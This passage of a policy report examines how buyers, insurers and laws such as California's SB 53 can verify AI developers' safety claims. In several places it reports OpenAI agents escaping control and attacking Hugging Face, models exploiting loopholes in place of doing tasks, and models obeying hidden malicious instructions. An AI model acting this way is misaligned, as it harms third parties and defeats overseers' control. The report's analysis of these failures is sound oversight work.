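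The Future of Life Institute concedes much of the criticism. It assumes that companies' official reports are true, finds it hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice, and says its method may undervalue a good safety culture. It also cannot assess how much companies spend on protecting model weights, because they rarely disclose it. The grades are still useful for spotting a developer that has published no safety rules, but much less useful for choosing between OpenAI and Google DeepMind, whose scores differ by 0.27.

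OpenAI's result shows how little a single grade can reveal. OpenAI led the risk-assessment category because of its broad tests and its work with outside testers, but its agents attacked Hugging Face later that month. The Future of Life Institute had also advised OpenAI to evaluate the risks of using a model internally before its staff used it widely. A buyer who read that recommendation would have learned more about the company's weak point than one who read only the C+.

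A rating can also come from testing the models. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (2026) reports that Gray Swan, an AI safety company, launched a tracker covering 17 benchmarks on 1 December 2026. One measures how often a model exploits a loophole instead of doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did so in 0.8% of cases and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Another tests whether a model follows malicious instructions hidden in material it reads, such as a document an attacker sends to the hospital. Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best, following them within 15 attacks 2.3% of the time, while a model from Nvidia followed them 94.3% of the time.

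Google's models came near the bottom of one test and at the top of another, so a single grade for the company would have misled a buyer of either model. The tracker avoids this by rating each model separately, but it does not cover the developer's production conditions.

### OpenAI's customers after the Hugging Face attack

The events of summer 2026 are a weak test of whether customers punish unsafe practices. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that OpenAI's staff did not notice for several days that the company's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Customers had been unable to see this risk before it became world news in late July. If they cared enough about how a developer controls its internal models, some should then have left OpenAI.

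Press reports of OpenAI's revenue suggest the opposite. In mid-August, *ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO* (The Business Times, 2026) reported annualised revenue of just over $40 billion. *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (Axios, 2026), citing unnamed sources, reported a figure near $70 billion by 29 September. If the figures are accurate and comparable, monthly revenue rose from about $3.3 billion to $5.8 billion after the attack became public. OpenAI has not confirmed the later figure, and the two may not be comparable, since a run rate can include one-off sales that recurring revenue excludes.

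Even accurate figures would not show what OpenAI would have earned without the attack. Demand for AI was already growing, and a customer may keep a model it distrusts because no other does the job as well. The attack may also have impressed some buyers, because it showed that OpenAI's models could find a weakness nobody had used before.

The number of paying customers allows a better comparison. Ramp, a company that handles business expenses, counts how many of its American customers pay each developer by card or invoice. In April, 34.4% paid Anthropic and 32.3% paid OpenAI. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* gives 43.8% and 39.8% for August, the first full month after the disclosure.

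| | Average monthly gain, April to July | Gain in August |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2.5 percentage points | 0.09 |
| Anthropic | 3.0 percentage points | 0.34 |

OpenAI's growth almost stopped in August, but Anthropic's also slowed sharply. Between April and August, OpenAI's growth rate fell by 2.4 points and Anthropic's by 2.7. If Ramp measured both months in the same way, this gives no sign that customers turned against OpenAI in particular. Ramp's sample leans towards technology companies backed by venture capital, which may react differently from hospitals.

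Some customers could still have left without it showing in the figures. About 4% of business customers cancel OpenAI or Anthropic each month, according to Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month* (2026). If Ramp's sample has 50,000 companies, about 19,900 of them would be OpenAI customers, and roughly 800 of those would cancel in an ordinary month. OpenAI's net gain in August would be only 45 companies. That gain would be the same if another 200 had left because of the attack and 200 more than usual had joined.

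Customers can also move most of their work elsewhere without cancelling. About 79% of Anthropic's business customers also pay OpenAI, and Ramp would count a company that cut its OpenAI spending by 90% as a customer of both. This makes lock-in a less convincing explanation for OpenAI's resilience. An investor's survey of technology chiefs at large companies, described in TechRadar's *OpenAI models are the top favorites for enterprise users right now*, found that 81% were testing or using at least three model families. Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* describes switching costs between the two developers' coding tools as minimal. Many customers could have left easily, but the available figures don't show that large numbers did.

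Price had a clearer effect on what businesses bought. Ramp found that the effective price of AI had fallen 41% from its peak in March, and that some companies had made cheaper models the default for their staff. Those companies responded to a cost on their monthly bill, which doesn't reflect an attack on a third party.

### How an insurer could price an audit

Insurers have a stronger reason than most customers to read an audit report, because they pay for covered losses. A developer can also show an insurer confidential findings that it would never publish.

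Suppose an insurer offers each of 100 developers a policy that pays up to $10 million. As in the earlier example of strict and lenient auditors, 40 of the developers are safe and 60 are not. A safe developer has a 1% chance each year of a claim for the full amount, and an unsafe one has a 4% chance. The insurer spends 70% of its premiums on claims and keeps the rest for costs and profit, so

premium = chance of a claim × $10 million / 0.7.

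Without audits, the average chance of a claim is 2.8% and everyone pays $400,000. Audits let the insurer charge different prices.

| Audit result | Chance of a claim | Premium |
|---|---|---|
| No audits available | 2.8% | $400,000 |
| Passed by the strict auditor | 1.4% | $201,000 |
| Failed by the strict auditor | 3.9% | $556,000 |
| Passed by the lenient auditor | 2.5% | $351,000 |
| Failed by the lenient auditor | 3.8% | $538,000 |

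A pass from the strict auditor saves a developer $199,000 a year on insurance, while a pass from the lenient one saves $49,000, so insurers would give developers a reason to choose the strict auditor. Other customers give developers that reason only if they can tell the two auditors apart. The larger saving would not pay for the cheapest level of audit, which Brundage and colleagues estimate at $300,000 or more. With $30 million of cover, that saving would rise to about $596,000 a year, enough to pay for most audits at that level.

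An insurer could also use an audit to decide what to exclude. If the auditor did not examine the machines that store the model's weights, the policy might not cover theft of the weights. The policy might also cover a new model only after somebody has tested it. Such exclusions would make a developer's insurance broker ask about the scope of an audit, which few customers do.

Insurers have often written general business policies without mentioning AI, which leaves them and their customers unsure whether the policies cover AI-related losses. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude such losses, though AIG said it had no immediate plans to use the exclusion. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for many American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026.

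Specialist insurers have begun to sell the cover that other insurers are dropping. In 2025 the start-up Armilla launched a policy through Lloyd's of London for losses from AI tools that perform worse than expected, and the company behind the AIUC-1 standard insures AI agents. These policies mostly concern how a product behaves, so they give the hospital's supplier little reason to ask how the developer made the model.

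Brundage and colleagues want governments to decide quickly on insurers' requests for exclusions, and to require frontier developers that sell to the state to have explicit cover for AI risks. Two of the paper's authors work for the AI Underwriting Company, which sells such cover, but the recommendation is still sound. If a policy covers AI only by not excluding it, its price is unlikely to depend on how careful the developer is, whereas an insurer that covers AI explicitly has to price the risk.

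### Losses that no policy would pay

Insurance works best when claims are independent. If 10,000 companies each buy $10 million of cover for $400,000, the insurer collects $4 billion and expects about 280 claims a year, costing $2.8 billion. But if they all use the same model, a single fault could affect them all in the same week, leading to $100 billion in claims. An insurer can protect itself by capping the total it will pay for any one model, but customers then bear the remaining loss.

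Some losses would exceed any cap. No insurer could compensate the victims of an engineered pandemic that killed millions, or of an AI system that escaped human control and disabled a country's power and banking. A bad enough disaster might leave no working courts or insurers to settle the claims. Policies also commonly exclude war, and since 2023 Lloyd's has required its insurers to exclude the most severe state-backed cyberattacks from specialist cyber policies. A foreign government could cause that kind of loss by stealing a model's weights and using them to cripple another country.

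The cap also limits how much an insurer will pay to prevent a disaster. Suppose a developer has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $10 billion of damage. Better security that halved this risk would prevent $5 million of expected harm a year. But an insurer whose policy pays at most $100 million would save only $50,000 a year in expected claims, so it has no reason to offer a discount much larger than that. If the security costs $1 million a year, the developer would not buy it for the discount alone.

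## Penalties for false claims and legal benefits for verified ones

An insurer without an audit report has to price its policy partly on the developer's own statements, and the hospital usually has to rely partly on them too. The law can make these statements more believable without anyone checking each one, if a developer caught lying loses more than it gained.

### When lying stops paying

Let G be the developer's gain from a false statement, p the chance that an authority catches and punishes it, and F the penalty. Lying fails to pay when

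p × F > G.

Suppose a system card states that an outside team tested the final model with its safeguards off. If the inequality holds, only a developer that arranged those tests has reason to make this claim, so the hospital can believe it even though any developer could write it.

SB 53, California's law on frontier developers, sets a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation. A developer might skip a month of outside testing, claim to have done it, and sell an extra $100 million by releasing its model a month early. If it keeps 25 cents of each extra dollar, it gains $25 million. A single maximum penalty would not deter it even if punishment were certain. With a 20% chance of punishment, a $1 million penalty deters only gains below $200,000. The act does not explain how to count violations, and a court might count each false sentence separately. Even then, at a 20% chance of punishment,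 the expected penalty would exceed the developer's gain only if the court counted more than 125 violations.

The EU's AI Act allows much larger fines, up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for developers of general-purpose models. A developer with a turnover of €40 billion could be fined up to €1.2 billion. However, the European Commission has to keep fines proportionate and would rarely impose the maximum.

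| Penalty | Amount | Chance of punishment needed to outweigh a gain of 25 million |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | Even certainty is not enough |
| SB 53, 30 violations | $30 million | 83% |
| EU, one-twentieth of the cap | €60 million | 42% |
| EU, the full cap | €1.2 billion | 2.1% |

Heavy penalties can also make honest developers vague. A company that fears an expensive mistake may write that it "works with a range of outside experts", which is nearly impossible to prove false and useless to buyers. SB 53 reduces this fear by exempting statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, although careless developers could also try to use this exemption as a defense in court. Penalties therefore work better when the law requires developers to disclose specific facts, such as the testers' names, the dates of testing and the version tested.

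### Who can act on a false or missing statement

SB 53 forbids every frontier developer to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their safety frameworks. But the penalty clause in the California Legislature's text covers only large developers, and only the state's attorney general can sue to enforce it. A frontier developer with $400 million in revenue doesn't count as large, so it would break the act by lying about catastrophic risk but owe no penalty under it.

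The attorney general can also seek penalties when a large developer fails to publish a required document, report an incident or follow its framework. Without that power, developers could avoid penalties for false claims by disclosing nothing.

California's separate law on training data has no enforcement provision of its own. In a commentary, the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) expects the attorney general to rely on the Unfair Competition Law, which covers deceptive business practices generally. At the time of writing, he had not explained how detailed the required summary must be or begun enforcing the law. xAI has challenged the law in court, arguing that it takes the company's trade secrets without compensation.

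The Unfair Competition Law could be a bigger threat than SB 53. It allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, and courts can count each misleading communication as a separate violation. At the maximum penalty, 10,000 misleading communications would cancel the $25 million gain in the example.

The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models since August 2026. It can request a developer's documentation, evaluate the model, and fine a developer that gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. Receiving an information request does not mean that a developer has broken the law.

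In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive claims by almost any company, but it usually can't fine a company for a first deception. It obtains an order and can seek penalties if the company breaks it, so a developer mainly faces legal fees and bad publicity the first time. Investors can also sue over misleading statements that affected the share price, which matters more now that Anthropic is a listed company.

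Under the False Claims Act, a supplier that knowingly makes a false claim for federal money owes three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim. The falsehood must have mattered to the government's decision to pay. An agency that never asked about the security of a model's weights would therefore have a weak case against a developer that lied about it, but the case would be much stronger if the agency had made a recent audit a condition of payment. Little could be recovered on the introductory $1 contracts, because triple the loss would be only $3.

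### The accusations against OpenAI

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had classed the model as a "high" cybersecurity risk. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the framework required such models to have safeguards against deception, sabotage of safety research and hidden abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

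OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with SB 53. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had to apply the safeguards only if a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to work alone for extended periods. Its tests and experts had found that this model lacked such autonomy, although OpenAI admitted it had no definitive way to measure autonomy.

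OpenAI may always have meant the rule that way, but it published this interpretation in the safety report that accompanied the model. A duty to follow its own rule hardly restrains a developer that can decide on release day what the rule means. A developer can also call a change a clarification to try to avoid SB 53's duty to publish and justify material changes. The allegation is partly about disclosure, since it concerns whether OpenAI did what it promised in its public framework. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation.

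*OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) describes a broader complaint that the Midas Project made in September. In May, OpenAI had published a new framework to satisfy SB 53, in which it promised to assign each new model one of three risk tiers in each of four categories: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI assigned no tiers in the system cards for a preview of GPT-5.6, the full GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra. It had instead assessed GPT-5.6 and Astra under its older framework, which the Midas Project says does not cover loss of control.

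OpenAI again said it was confident in its compliance. It described the older framework as the foundation of its approach and the new one as an explanation of how its practices fit the regulations, but this does not explain why the tiers are missing. This complaint is directly about disclosure. The maximum penalty would be $3 million if a court counted one violation per release, or $12 million if it counted every missing tier.

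Anyone could have noticed the missing tiers on the day of each release, so the chance of detection was close to 100%. But the p in the formula also includes the chance that somebody acts. The attorney general sued OpenAI two months later, but news reports of the suit do not mention a claim under SB 53.

### California's lawsuit

The suit followed the July attack on Hugging Face. Pho (2026) notes in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 had not required OpenAI to report the attack, because the state considered it below the law's threshold. The law counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the same attack was reportable under European law, though future attacks may not be.

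Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in September and subpoenaed OpenAI soon after. He sued the company in San Francisco on 16 November. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* calls the suit the first by a state over the cyberattacks. Bonta accuses OpenAI of misleading consumers about how safely it tests its models, and of creating a public nuisance by endangering the public.

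The first accusation is about disclosure. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, Bonta's office alleges that OpenAI promised strict controls and constant oversight of its experiments while it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. No customer could have checked this promise about production conditions. The nuisance accusation is about conduct, and Bonta could have made it even if OpenAI had said nothing about its testing.

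The two sides also disagree about what OpenAI has told the state, and no court has tested the state's allegations. Bonta's office says the company admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing but did not answer detailed questions about those incidents. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered the subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026) reports that OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it briefed the office several times. The company also objects that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI developer has identified. That may be a fair objection to the state's choice of defendant, but it does not settle whether OpenAI's own statements were true.

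Bonta wants a judge to order changes at OpenAI and make it give up any profits from the practices he calls risky, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Taking back the profit is a limited deterrent because a developer with a 20% chance of punishment keeps its gain four times out of five. To make lying unprofitable, the court would have to add a penalty of G × (1 − p)/p, where G is the gain and p is the chance of punishment. For a gain of $25 million and a 20% chance of punishment, the added penalty would be $100 million.

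The suit may help buyers most by revealing facts. Daniel Ho, the Stanford professor who re-examined the restaurant grades in Los Angeles, told Myrow that the pretrial exchange of evidence could produce a fuller account of what happened. An early settlement could prevent this.

Other official action is less closely tied to disclosure.

| Matter | Does it concern disclosure? | Position in November 2026 |
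|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex allegation | Partly: whether OpenAI kept to its published framework | OpenAI disputes it |
| Missing risk tiers | Yes | OpenAI disputes it |
| California's suit | Partly: statements about testing, as well as the testing itself | Untested in court |
| FTC inquiry into the AI industry | Unclear, because the FTC can pursue both deceptive statements and unfair conduct | Under way, and could take years |
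| Florida's suit | Mostly about ChatGPT as a product, though it includes deception claims | Pending |
| Suits by eight other states | Mostly about harm to ChatGPT's users | Pending |

Florida has gone beyond its original complaint and asked a court to stop OpenAI's work on frontier models unless a third party oversees it, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*. This request would directly control the conditions under which models are produced instead of informing buyers about those conditions.

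### Employees who know the truth

Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describes SB 53 as trusting companies to design and disclose their own safety practices while giving government bodies the power to check them. The advocacy group ARI, in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), objects that the act provides no systematic way to do the checking. ARI expects enforcement to depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The act's text supports ARI's objection, since it lets the attorney general sue but doesn't require anyone to inspect developers routinely.

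That makes employees important, because they may know that a statement is false when no outsider could. Suppose ten employees know that the outside tests never took place, and each has a 5% chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it is 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰). If legal protection doubles each person's chance to 10%, the combined chance rises to 65%. The penalty needed to deter a false claim worth $25 million then falls from about $62 million to $38 million, if every report leads to punishment. In practice the combined chance would be lower, because colleagues share the same fears. Protection also helps less when fewer people know. With three employees, it raises the chance from 14% to 27%.

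SB 53 forbids frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. If an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, for example, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports, give each person who makes a report monthly updates, and share the reports with their directors every quarter.

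The protection is narrow, however. It covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an accountant who noticed that nobody had paid the outside testers would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Employees can report to the attorney general, federal authorities, their managers or colleagues with the authority to investigate, but SB 53 does not list outside evaluators. This part of the act might not protect someone dismissed for talking to those evaluators. Two former OpenAI employees said they lost their jobs for that reason, though this is disputed. Extending the protection to what staff tell auditors would help auditors who depend on interviews.

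Employees also have financial reasons not to report. According to Regulatory Oversight's *California charts the frontier with first law setting reporting and compliance requirements* (2025), whistleblowers who sue under SB 53 can obtain only court orders and their lawyers' fees. An employee with $2 million in unvested shares would risk losing them for no reward. Under the federal False Claims Act, a successful whistleblower usually receives between 15% and 30% of what the government recovers. Rewards can also attract weak accusations, but accusers have to pay for a lawyer and persuade a court.

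CalMatters reports that California's November recommendations would extend the protection to contractors and former employees. Former employees are useful witnesses because a developer can no longer fire them, and contractors may have seen the machines or tests that a company describes to the public.

### What a developer gains from an audit

Penalties discourage false claims but give developers little reason to have true ones verified. Some laws offer a legal benefit for verification.

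According to Mondaq, courts may treat an audit under California's SB 813 as a mitigating factor in a lawsuit, although the act's wording leaves unclear how much weight it would carry. If a developer has a 5% chance each year of facing a $100 million claim, and an audit cuts its chance of losing from 50% to 40%, the audit saves an expected $500,000 a year. That is about what Brundage and colleagues estimate an audit costs at the lowest assurance level, and half their estimate for the next level.

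An audit can also be used against the developer that paid for it. If the audit finds that model weights are poorly secured and the developer does nothing, the report may become the best evidence for anyone harmed after the weights are stolen. This risk encourages developers to fix the problems auditors find, but also to keep awkward subjects out of the audit's scope.

SB 813 makes audits cheaper by directing the state to accept earlier work for substantially similar requirements, such as an ISO/IEC 42001 audit, once someone has checked it for gaps. That check needs to be strict because auditors of a management system may not have examined any model.

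Connecticut's pilot works much like California's rule. According to AI Frontiers, certification by one of the pilot's approved verifiers would help a company in court but not shield it entirely.

The EU rewards developers for signing its Code of Practice. Under the European Commission's guidelines, officials focus on whether signatories follow the code, while other developers must show in another way that they comply with the law and may receive more requests for information. The Commission also considers a developer's commitments under the code when it sets a fine. Even so, Meta refused to sign in 2025, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

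A signature is an unverified promise, so the hospital should treat it as weak evidence. Lighter supervision can also make lying more profitable. If it reduced the chance of punishment from 50% to 20%, the expected cost of a €60 million fine would fall from €30 million to €12 million, and the lie worth €25 million would be profitable again. Regulators could avoid this by asking signatories fewer routine questions while still checking a random sample of their answers.

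### Protection from lawsuits

An early draft of SB 813 would have shielded certified developers from lawsuits. Fathom, which backed that draft, turned a proposal by Dean Ball, a policy analyst who now works at OpenAI, into model legislation. Ball compares private verification to bank supervision. Virginia has directed a state commission to study private verification. Supporters expect legal protection to attract developers that would never otherwise volunteer for an audit. The main objection is that a developer safe from lawsuits has no financial reason to do more than the standard requires.

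Both effects are real, and an example shows when each is larger. Suppose the expected harm from a developer's model is $60 million. Meeting the certification standard costs $10 million and cuts the harm to $30 million. A further precaution costs $5 million and cuts the harm to $18 million. The developer compares these costs with the damages it expects to pay, which may be only a fraction of the harm.

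| Share of the harm the developer expects to pay | Its choice without protection | Its choice if certification removes all liability |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | No precautions | No precautions |
| 25% | No precautions | Meet the standard |
| 50% | Meet the standard and add the further precaution | Meet the standard |

In the 25% row, protection prevents $30 million of harm at a cost of $10 million. In the 50% row, it saves the developer $5 million but adds $12 million of harm. The case for protection is therefore strongest where lawsuits are a weak threat. This is probably true of the most severe risks, because victims may be unable to prove which model helped an attacker, and a large enough disaster would bankrupt the developer before it finished paying damages. Patients can more easily trace harm from the everyday errors of a letter-writing product, so protection there would remove a useful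 incentive.

The result also depends on the auditor. In the 25% row, a developer without precautions expects to pay $15 million in damages. The strict auditor from the earlier example would pass it 10% of the time, so applying for a certificate would only reduce its expected damages to $13.5 million. Meeting the standard is the better choice because it costs about $10.4 million, including the small risk of a wrongful fail. The lenient auditor would pass an unsafe developer 60% of the time, reducing its expected damages to $6 million, so the developer would apply without taking precautions. Full protection therefore makes lenient auditors far more valuable to unsafe developers than any premium from the hospital could.

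Treating an audit as evidence, as California does, is a weaker incentive both to take precautions and to drop them. If an audit cut expected damages by 10%, the developer in the 50% row would still take both precautions, and the one in the 25% row would still take none. With a 30% cut, the developer in the 50% row would drop the further precaution, and the one in the 25% row would still take none. A court can correct for some of this because it can also consider whether the developer went beyond the standard or ignored a weakness the standard had missed.
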